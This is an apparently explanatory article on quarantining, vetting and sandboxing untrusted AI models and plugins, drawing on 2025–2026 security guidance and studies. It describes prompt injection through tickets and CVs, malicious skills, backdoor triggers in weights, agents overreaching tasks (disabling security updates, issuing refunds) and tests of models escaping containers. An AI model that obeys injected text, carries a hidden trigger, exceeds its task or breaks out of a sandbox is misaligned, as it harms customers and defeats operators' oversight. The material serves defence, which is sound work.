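# Containing untrusted AI models and plugins before they reach production data

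## What is untrusted, and what containment means

Containment means running untrusted software so that the damage stays small if the software proves faulty or hostile. The problem is about as old as the shared computer. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program read data while ensuring that it cannot release that data. Organisations now have the same problem with artificial intelligence. Many run models that somebody else trained and extend them with plugins, add-on software that gives a model data to read or actions to take. A model, plugin or tool is untrusted when its user cannot vouch for its code, its training or its behaviour. Most untrusted components may well be harmless, but the user cannot tell which. The user wants to protect production data, the live records on which the organisation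 and its customers depend.

Suppose that a firm receives 2,000 support tickets a day. It wants a downloaded model to read each ticket, look up the customer's account and write a reply, and it wants another company's scheduling plugin to book call-backs and repair visits. The model would be an agent, meaning a model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. The example is based on a scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six government cyber security agencies wrote together and published in May 2026. In that scenario, the organisation adds a scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on stored permission decisions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should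 require a new check for every request. Poor separation between systems lets the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### How the parts connect

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Other software, called the runtime, carries out any actions requested in the model's output. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, traced this process in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and in similar systems. When an event such as a message arrives, the runtime assembles a prompt from standing instructions, stored memory, descriptions of the available tools and the message itself. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches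 a fixed number of steps.

In the support firm, a ticket would start the cycle. The model's output requests an account lookup, and the runtime queries the customer database with a credential, a key or token that proves the caller is authorized. The runtime then adds the customer's record to the list of messages, alongside the ticket and the plugin's description of itself. Because the model reaches the database only through the runtime, the harm it can cause by misbehaving depends largely on which credentials its tools use.

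Plugins include both tools and skills. Pirch and colleagues distinguish tools, which are programs with defined inputs, from skills, which are written descriptions of how to reach a goal and may include programs. The model's output determines at run time which tools run, and the same skill can lead to different actions when the surrounding text differs, so reading a skill is not enough to know what an agent will do with it. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills in February 2026. Marketplaces offered more than a million skills by May, so the known malicious ones are a small share, but others may have gone undetected.

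Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model the way an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted actor whose every request the system must check. The runtime then corresponds to the kernel, the core of the operating system that does the checking. The four agents they examined did poorly by that standard, because all of them put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context and enforced file access rules at the same privilege level at which they processed input.

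### Four grounds for distrust

A component can deserve distrust for quite different reasons, and a measure that deals with one of them may do nothing about another.

A model file can contain hidden code that runs when someone loads it, before the model produces any output, and a plugin is itself code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also warn of attackers who publish malicious tools under legitimate or similar names, and of tools that load new packages while they run. A plugin that does this can change after the firm has inspected it.

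A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to input, may hold a planted trigger. Someone who controls part of the training can make a model behave normally until a particular phrase or situation occurs. A scan for program code would not find the trigger, because it is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned. The six agencies mention this only briefly, under data poisoning (corrupt or malicious training data) and model manipulation.

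Text that the model reads may steer it, even when the file and the weights are both clean. For example, a customer, or someone posing as one, writes a ticket that contains instructions, and the model follows them.

The model may also overreach while pursuing its operator's task, even with no attacker involved. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. A support model told to close tickets quickly could close them unresolved, or give refunds to end conversations.

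Checking the plugin's publisher helps against hidden code but not against a hostile ticket. Training a model to resist hostile tickets does not remove a trigger already planted in it. Limiting what the component can reach helps in all these cases, because it does not depend on knowing why the component went wrong.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

A sandbox is the usual technical means of setting such limits. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a "restricted, controlled execution environment" that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorised to use. In practice, a sandbox limits the files, networks and other systems that a program inside it can reach.

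Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary lists both confinement and "complete isolation", in which no information or control flows between compartments. The support firm can come close to complete isolation in testing, which needs no real customers, but not in live use, where the job is to read customers' records and write to people outside. Live use is a confinement problem, and a harder one, because the program must have both the data and a way to send something out.

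European law uses "sandbox" for something else. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which companies may develop and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under the supervision of the public authority that set it up (Marcelin 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*). The idea goes back to British regulation of financial technology in 2016. Spain opened its AI sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Each member state had to have one, alone or with others, by August 2026, but the EU has since moved the deadline for national authorities to 2 August 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

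A regulatory sandbox reduces uncertainty about the law. Its definition does not limit which files or network addresses a program can reach, and it allows tests in real-world conditions. A vendor's statement that its product has "been through a sandbox" could refer to a regulatory sandbox or a technical one, so a buyer should ask which.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A component should be able to reach only what it needs. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The aim is to limit the damage from an accident or error, and to reduce the number of programs that someone must audit after a misuse. Universities still teach from the 1975 text. For example, Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) includes the original page in its slides for a computer security course.

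Two other principles on that page matter for AI components. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object for authority. Under this principle, any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check deserves suspicion. The 2026 scheduling scenario depends on that shortcut.

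Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A developer can list the permissions a conventional app needs because its purpose is fixed, but an agent's purpose depends on what the user asks for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent should be allowed only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The operator can wipe the agent's context before working out the new permissions, which is secure but discards what the agent has gathered, or derive them from the existing context, which now contains text from strangers. The paper leaves this as an open research problem. The problem is easier for the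 support firm than for the maker of a general assistant, because the firm's tickets probably fall into a few dozen types and it can fix the permissions for each type in advance.

Even a program with sensible permissions can use them on the wrong person's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives an example, which he calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, recorded statistics on its own use, so staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory. That directory also held the company's billing file. A user asked the compiler to write debugging output to a file and gave the billing file's name. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

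Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler had been correct until the staff added the licence. He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its access for a person who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and authorises its use. The user would have had to supply a token for the billing file, but had none.

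The support model is in the compiler's position, with access from the firm and requests from strangers. It is worse off in one respect, because it is open to prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text in its input as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. SQL injection is an older flaw, in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can cure it because a database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks it quite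 possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that filtering out instructions from strangers is difficult because agents need to take up new instructions as they work. For example, an agent learns to use a tool from its documentation, which is meant to change the agent's behaviour. They compare this with web pages that load code from third parties. Browsers manage that risk by tracking where each script came from and isolating it, but agents can seldom establish the source of an instruction and have no dependable way to isolate it.

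David C puts more weight on ordinary, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. He passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. For the support firm, this means that while the model is working on a customer's ticket, its credential should open only that customer's account.

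### From quarantine to wider use

In practice, containment is a process in which the operator widens access step by step and can narrow it again. The support firm would begin with quarantine, storing the model and the plugin where nothing can run them and checking where they came from and what they contain. It would then test them in an isolated sandbox, on data that resembles customer records but has no link to live systems. In restricted live use, the model and plugin would handle a small share of real tickets. Their credentials would be valid only for named resources, named actions and a limited time, and staff would approve anything hard to reverse. In wider use, they would handle more tickets with more freedom of action. Before each increase in access, a component must pass a check called a promotion gate.

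The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend most of these practices separately, including verifying the origin of third-party components, testing in sandboxes before release, and phased deployment with rollback. Quarantine comes first, to catch hidden code. An isolated test can then reveal overreach without harm. A planted trigger may pass through both stages, and a hostile ticket may not exist until the system is live, so the restrictions on live use must be designed as if something bad got through.

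### The joint guidance and the pressure for wider use

The agencies behind the May 2026 guidance are the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort the risks of agents into five kinds:

- Privilege risks come from too much access. In their scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's power to change contracts and approve payments, while the audit logs look legitimate.
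- Design and configuration risks come from the set-up, such as unreviewed third-party parts or permissions that the system checks only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks include shortcuts, deception and manipulation. An update agent with broad write access also deletes firewall logs, because a malicious insider slipped that request into a routine one.
- Structural risks arise from connections. One agent's invented output becomes another's fact, and agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions.
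- Accountability risks appear afterwards, when several agents have contributed to a wrong payment and fragmented logs do not reveal which one caused it.

These scenarios are constructed, so they show how agents can fail but not how often they do. The agencies still advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give it broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. Until evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to expect surprises and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The Canadian partner, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, issued its own edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July and modified the page in September.

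Companies that sell the technology want it to spread faster. In *Managing risk to accelerate agentic AI value creation* (2026), an October advertisement on the trade site Risk.net, the network-equipment maker Cisco argues that banks can adopt agents faster by aligning risks, controls and capabilities for each use. The advertisement is evidence of little beyond what Cisco wants, but the disagreement is real. Cisco's position implies that good enough controls can make a sensitive task acceptable, while the agencies doubt that anyone can yet show that the controls are good enough. Many smaller firms do not face this question yet. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?*, from October 2026, cites a survey in which 43% of small and medium Australian businesses reported some use of AI, with agents still largely untried.

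On a plain reading, the support firm's full plan falls outside the agencies' advice, because account records are sensitive and refunds move money. Parts of the plan fit better. The model could sort tickets by topic and draft answers to general questions without any account access, and the plugin could see free appointment slots without names. The firm could also keep a person in charge of every reply, but at one minute each, 2,000 replies a day would take over 33 hours, the full working time of more than four people. If nobody checked and one reply in a hundred had an error, the errors would reach 20 customers a day.

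## Quarantining model files and plugins before they are loaded

The support firm has to finish its quarantine checks before anyone opens the downloaded model, because just opening it can cause harm. To use a saved model, a program has to load it by reading the file and rebuilding the model in memory. Some file formats contain only numbers and labels, but others contain instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer carries out as it loads the file.

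### How loading can run code

The best-known format that works by instructions is pickle, which comes with the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of commands for a small interpreter inside Python. Most of the commands create or combine ordinary values, but some fetch a Python function by name and call it. Developers like pickle because this lets it save almost any object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that it also lets whoever writes the file make the computer call nearly any function, including one that runs system commands. The function runs with the permissions of the person who loaded the file.

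Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found pickle files in about 44.9% of them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Newer models may well use pickle less, but the lower figure does not measure a decline because *DITTO* left out older repositories. Some of the pickle files it found came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a well-known publisher does not guarantee a safer format.

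The firm can avoid the problem by choosing a format with no commands in it. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, holds only the model's weights, so the loader has no function to call. If a model comes only as pickle, the firm can use a restricted loader. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, has a weights-only setting that still reads pickle but blocks any function outside a short approved list. This setting has been the default since version 2.6.

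The cyber security agencies of Australia and seven other countries recommend both measures in joint guidance on AI supply chains from March 2026. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the copy published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that such methods "rarely have significant downsides". That looks optimistic for restricted loading. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one model needed a function that the weights-only setting refuses. Some library maintainers have switched the setting off in their own software so that users' models load. The support firm therefore needs to check whether its loading software keeps the setting on, as well as which version of PyTorch it has.

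Restricted loaders also have flaws. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an error in PyTorch's weights-only setting that let a crafted file corrupt memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools advertised as offering safer loading. Both describe the model in JSON, a text format for data, but the JSON names the code that the loader should rebuild, and the loaders did not check those names strictly enough. In one case, Keras ignored its "safe mode" without warning for an older file type. The maintainers fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code".

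People still find the name "safe mode" reassuring. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners two pieces of loading code that differed only in whether safe mode was on. Average comfort was 4.5 out of 10 with it off and 7.8 with it on, and the number of practitioners worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8.

### What a weights-only file leaves untouched

Weights are useless without code that determines how to combine them. For a standard design, that code is already in a library the firm uses. A new design often needs its own scripts, which the publisher puts next to the weights. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026), when a user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting, the loading library downloads Python files from the publisher's repository and runs them with the user's full permissions. The study identified around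 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites. So the support firm could pick a SafeTensors file, load it correctly and still run a stranger's program. Choosing a model that the standard library supports is simpler. Otherwise, someone has to review the scripts as they would any other outside code.

A safe format does not remove a planted trigger either, and only tests of behaviour might find one. According to the joint guidance, attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. Those pieces do nothing until other code reassembles and runs them, which is another reason to keep unknown scripts out. Compressing a model or training it further can break up the hidden pieces, but often makes the model perform somewhat worse.

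### Storage and scanning

Intake begins with storage on an isolated machine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which lists changes to the joint guidance, reports that the March update added advice to quarantine outside data sets on dedicated isolated systems until organisations have tested them. The same reasoning applies to model files, though the agencies did not write the advice for them. Isolated storage prevents someone from loading the file by accident and preserves an untouched original for later comparison, but it does not detect problems in the file. The firm should store the whole delivery there, including scripts and configuration files.

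The next step is to run a model scanner, which usually reads the file without loading it and looks for functions that could do harm. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes scanners as the most widely deployed protection for pickle models. Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, runs several.

Three studies have measured how well scanners work. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, most of them real. Qin and colleagues assembled 92 malicious and 959 harmless files. In *Beyond F1*, a study from eBay, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) built artificial files and counted each group of close variants as one, which gave 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups.

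| Tool | Tested by | Malicious items missed | Harmless items flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | Kellas and colleagues | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | Kellas and colleagues | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| Weights-only setting (loader) | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall (loader) | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |
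| ModelScan (scanner) | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% of those scanned | 4.9% of those scanned |
| PickleScan (scanner) | Qin and colleagues | 0% of those scanned | 28.7% of those scanned |
| DITTO (scanner) | Qin and colleagues | 0 of 92 | about 7 of 959 |
| ModelScan (scanner) | Lan and colleagues | 0, but no verdict on 48 of 70 | 0, but no verdict on 20 of 65 |
| ModelAudit (scanner) | Lan and colleagues | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 |

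The scanners ModelScan and ModelTracer look for a list of suspicious behaviours, so an attacker can evade them by using something that is not on the list. A scanner may also fail to find the pickle data because it unpacks the file differently from the library that will load it. Scanners also raise false alarms because harmless models use some of the same functions as malicious ones. For example, image-recognition models in the YOLO family routinely call a function that attackers also use.

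ModelScan's missing verdicts in the eBay study matter most for the support firm's procedure. Its accuracy score was perfect because every verdict it reached was correct, but it reached one for only 67 of the 135 groups. A firm that treats "no alert" as "clean" would have let through the malicious files in the other groups, so a file should stay in quarantine if its scan is incomplete.

Labels on a public site need the same caution, because they can miss dangerous files and flag harmless ones. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files that exploited the flaws they had found. The site labeled two of them "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that the site had marked "unsafe" in the popular new repositories and found every one harmless.

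DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, has the best figures in the table. It imitates the loading process without calling any risky function, records what the file would have done, and uses a language model to judge whether that looks like normal model loading. Its developers also assembled the test set, which includes attacks they designed, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The results also depend on which language model does the judging. With the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mainly simple demonstrations of an attack. An attacker could also put text in the file to persuade the language model that it is safe. DITTO withstood one such attempt in a preliminary test, but that is little evidence that it would withstand others.

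### How PickleBall restricts loading

PickleBall instead permits only the functions that a particular kind of model needs. A model file rarely comes with the program that created it, but the library that defines the model is public, so PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting from the model's definition. It notes which functions Python would call to rebuild the model, then repeats the search for every type of object stored inside until it finds no new types. This produces a list of functions that a file may fetch and a shorter list of functions that it may call.

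When someone loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's normal pickle loader and enforces the two lists. If the file fetches a function that is on neither list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. A harmless model can therefore still load when the forbidden item is a leftover, such as a record of training settings.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall with 16 libraries. It blocked all 84 malicious models, and 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%) loaded and gave the same answers as before, compared with 157 under the weights-only setting. Two YOLO libraries accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, so the failure rate at a firm would depend heavily on which library it uses. Creating the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing them slowed loading by a median of 1.75%.

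The researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 "malicious" models and concluded that it was harmless, so blocking it was probably a false alarm. An attacker might also be able to do damage by combining functions on the list. The developers knew of no such attack but had not ruled one out.

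### Hashes, inventories and the registry

After scanning, the firm checks that it has the file the publisher released. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. A digital signature ties the hash to whoever holds a secret key. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the firm knows that the file came from the keyholder and that nobody has altered it since.

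Signature and hash checks do not show that a file is harmless. The joint guidance points out that they cover nothing that happened before publication. A malicious publisher can sign a malicious model, and so can a thief who has taken over an honest publisher's account and key. Siddiq and colleagues list both stolen accounts and copies that an attacker alters in a local cache after download as threats. Verifying the hash again at loading catches altered copies, unless the attacker can also change the stored hash. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from an industry project, calls for the same repeated checks inside organisations that train models, because an insider with access to storage could change the weights between stages.

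The next step is the component inventory. The joint guidance calls for an "AI bill of materials", which lists what went into a model, including its training data sources and known limitations, and a similar list for ordinary software. An inventory lists only declared components, so it will not reveal hidden ones. It is most useful later, when a flaw is announced. After the PyTorch flaw became public in January 2026, a firm with a good inventory could look up which of its systems ran a version older than 2.10.0.

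Finally, somebody approves one exact version and enters it in a registry, a list of the versions that the organisation may use. The support firm's entry could record the hash, the source, the scan results, the required loading setting and the name of the approver. Approval at this point should only permit isolated testing because, under the joint guidance, each version should be tested as well as verified before use. The registry controls what reaches production only if engineers are blocked from downloading models straight from a public site to a production server.

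### Vetting a plugin

A plugin is meant to run code or give the model instructions, so no file format can make it safe. The firm can use the same intake process, but has more to read: the plugin's code, the packages it depends on, the descriptions it gives the model, and every later update.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the 2026 studies, gives a rough idea of the risk. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January and searched them automatically for suspicious code and instructions, which picked out 4,287. They ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and watched what it did. They saw something suspicious in 762 cases, reviewed those by hand, and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, about one in 630 of the whole collection. One actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious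 skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The true number of malicious skills was probably higher, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and nobody ran the 94,093 skills that had passed the first search. But most of the skills whose code looked suspicious were never confirmed as malicious, so a firm that relied on reading code alone would spend much of its time on false leads.

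Dependencies deserve particular attention. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and found that 607 of them (86.3%) described a harmless-looking task but required the user or agent to install a fake dependency first. A reviewer who checked only the skill's own files could have missed the harmful part. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller set, where 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills were disguised as harmless and 34 of those 82 were malicious installers.

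These figures describe how attackers work, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a randomly chosen skill is to be malicious. A few large campaigns also dominate the samples. In one such campaign, ClawHavoc, attackers placed nearly 1,200 skills in a major marketplace and stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser passwords, according to *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning each dependency to a specific version, verifying its hash and scanning it for known flaws. It wrote this advice for systems that train models, but the support firm can do the same for its plugin. The firm should also refuse any plugin that requires downloading unnamed software during installation.

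A plugin's description enters the model's prompt and can act as instructions, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like documentation. *MalSkillBench* describes two skills whose description files redefined the agent's identity and goals. Liu and colleagues searched for instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters, which don't appear on a formatted page. A reviewer should therefore read the raw text and question anything unrelated to the tool's purpose, such as instructions in a scheduling tool that have nothing to do with scheduling. Ordinary code scanners are little help in finding harmful instructions written in plain English.

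### Updates and remote tools

Quarantine checks apply only to the version that was checked. The joint guidance mentions an AI library that attackers compromised in 2024, so that people who installed it also received cryptocurrency-mining software. Sometimes the publisher makes the harmful change. In September 2025 the company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a plugin that let agents send email. Fifteen versions had worked as described, but the next one added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Checking the signature would not have caught this, because the new version came from the same publisher as the old ones.

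The support firm should turn off automatic updates and install the plugin only from its own approved copy. Each new version then goes into quarantine, where a reviewer can compare its code, dependencies and descriptions with those of the previous version before anyone retests it. Freezing versions also delays fixes. A firm that had frozen PyTorch before version 2.10.0 would have kept the flaw in its loader. Urgent security fixes therefore need a faster route through the same checks, with a named person who can approve them the day they arrive.

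Some plugins never arrive as a file. Many tools connect to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and their code may run on another company's server. Liu and colleagues excluded MCP servers from their study, so its rate of one in 630 does not apply to those servers. If the scheduling company hosts its own plugin, the support firm can save the descriptions it receives and block the connection when they change, but it cannot see changes to the plugin's code.

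### When the vendor keeps the model

The firm might also rent a model over the internet instead of downloading one. Any malicious code in the model file would then run on the vendor's computers instead of the firm's. But the firm gives up most of the checks described above, because it cannot scan the file, compute its hash or choose its format. It also may not notice when the vendor replaces the model. It can still quarantine whatever it receives from the vendor, such as connection software.

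For the rest, the support firm depends on questions, contracts and tests. The joint guidance suggests reviewing the vendor's security practices and record, and asking for a bill of materials. Contracts can limit the use of customer data for training, grant a right to audit, and settle who is responsible for what. The agencies also want suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. The firm would benefit from adding two terms of its own: access to a fixed model version, and notice before that version changes. A small customer may struggle to get audit rights from a large vendor, and the rights are useless unless the customer exercises them.

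Tests can partly replace inspection. The firm could keep a fixed set of invented tickets, record the model's answers at the start and run the set again at intervals. The joint guidance recommends such periodic tests and warns that the comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data. Some variation is normal because a model can answer the same ticket differently on different days. A marked shift suggests that something has changed, but it doesn't show what. If the vendor will not promise a fixed version, the firm has to assume that the vendor could replace the approved model at any time, and set the model's access accordingly.

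## Choosing an isolated environment and restricting its network

After quarantine, the support firm has approved copies of the model and the scheduling plugin, and it needs somewhere to run them. Its checks may have missed something, so it should choose a sandbox that would contain either component even if that component were malicious.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

A program can do arithmetic on its own, but it must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. The kernel controls the whole machine, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can usually reach everything else there. Sandboxes run on a host machine and differ mainly in how much of its kernel an untrusted program can reach.

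The lightest kind of isolated environment runs the program directly on the host and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) does this with two Linux features: Landlock, which limits the files and network ports a program can use, and seccomp, which blocks chosen types of system call. The tool requires Linux 6.12 or later but no administrator rights, and common programming tools ran in it unchanged once they had access to their temporary folders. The untrusted program still shares the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng do not claim to protect against flaws in it. For hostile programs from several customers on one machine, they recommend a small virtual machine instead.

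A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and gives it its own view of files, processes and the network. Nearly all Linux software runs in one. But all containers on a server share the same kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose every customer on that server (*Aquifer*, 2026). *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven published flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let programs escape from containers. Configuration mistakes can also let programs escape. In *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests in which advanced models were told to break out of containers. The models often succeeded when the containers had common configuration mistakes, but none solved the hardest tests.

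A user-space kernel is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. The best known is Google's gVisor, which answers most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the host. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host that those requests can reach.

Some programs misbehave in gVisor because it has to reproduce the behaviour of Linux and sometimes does so incorrectly. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 coding tests in ordinary containers and in gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% in ordinary containers. In gVisor it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the problems they found. One of those problems made a terminal program that should have been idle use almost an entire processor core. A firm testing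 gVisor also needs a baseline from ordinary containers, since about 13% of the tests failed even without gVisor.

A microVM is a small virtual machine that gives each program its own kernel and uses processor features to isolate it from the host. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud uses, and Kata Containers work this way. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the monitor (the program that creates the virtual machine and imitates its hardware) or in the host's support for virtualisation. On Linux that support is part of the host kernel, and Moore and Zenla cite earlier research that attacked Kata and Firecracker through it. MicroVMs also need processor features that many rented cloud servers do not make available, because those servers are themselves virtual machines. Tencent's engineers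 chose gVisor partly for that reason.

A full virtual machine emulates a complete computer, including many devices that a microVM leaves out. It can run almost any operating system, and *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) describes virtual machines as the only option for unmodified software that depends closely on a particular operating system. However, emulating the extra devices requires more code, in which an attacker might find a flaw.

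WebAssembly is another option. A developer compiles the program into a portable format, and a runtime executes it inside one block of memory. The program cannot address anything outside that block. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), which proposes WebAssembly for financial agents, calls the isolation "bulletproof". That is too strong, because the runtime is software on the host, and a flaw in it could expose whatever the runtime can reach. Compatibility is the larger obstacle for the support firm. Somebody would have to compile the scheduling plugin and all its dependencies into the new format, and the vendor may not supply the source code.

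Experts disagree about how gVisor compares with a virtual machine. Anthropic's guide *Securely deploying AI agents* rates both "excellent" if the operator sets them up correctly, and warns that virtual machines are not automatically safer. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* prefers full virtualisation and calls gVisor's guarantees "different and potentially weaker". Moore and Zenla also rank gVisor lower, but they sell a competing product. Both are clearly better than a plain container, and careless configuration could easily weaken isolation more than the choice between them would.

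### Start-up time, memory and speed

Published start-up times vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. Wang and Zheng give rough figures for launching each kind of sandbox. Moore and Zenla measured the total time until a container was running, on one machine with the software already downloaded.

| Sandbox | Wang and Zheng | Moore and Zenla |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (Sandlock) | about 6 ms | not tested |
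| Container (Docker) | about 300 ms | 572 ms |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | about 200 ms | 684 ms |
| MicroVM (Kata Containers) | not listed | 1,913 ms |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | about 100 ms | 2,422 ms |

Firecracker looks faster than Docker in one column and four times slower in the other. Its lower figure is close to the 125 ms that Anthropic gives for starting the virtual machine alone. To estimate how long a customer will wait, a firm should use the higher figure or, better still, measure its own set-up. Full virtual machines take seconds, according to *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, a page from the hosting company Fly.io.

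The following memory figures for microVMs and containers cover different things, so they do not show that microVMs use less memory. Lin, summarising the 2020 paper on Firecracker, gives an overhead of about 3 MB per Firecracker machine and 131 MB per machine under QEMU, a common program for running full virtual machines. Browserbase's *what is firecracker* explains that such figures leave out memory used by the guest system and its programs. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports about 50 MB for an idle container and 200 MB at its peak, which includes everything in the container.

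Once running, gVisor barely slows pure calculation but slows system calls considerably. According to Anthropic's guide, simple calls take about twice as long as normal, and programs that constantly open and close files take 10 to 200 times as long. An older account of its use at the Chinese company Ant, gVisor (2021), gives worse figures, with an overhead of about 800 nanoseconds for each intercepted call when an ordinary call took about 70. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes much of the overhead to the interception method the operator selects.

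These delays may hardly matter for an agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond. File reading slowed by 20–40%, but the agents did little reading while a user was waiting.

In Moore and Zenla's tests of microVMs, Firecracker ran at half of Docker's processing speed, while Kata almost matched Docker. They attribute Firecracker's result to the software that connected it to containers, which probably used only some of the four available processors. Browserbase puts the usual loss for microVMs at 2–8%.

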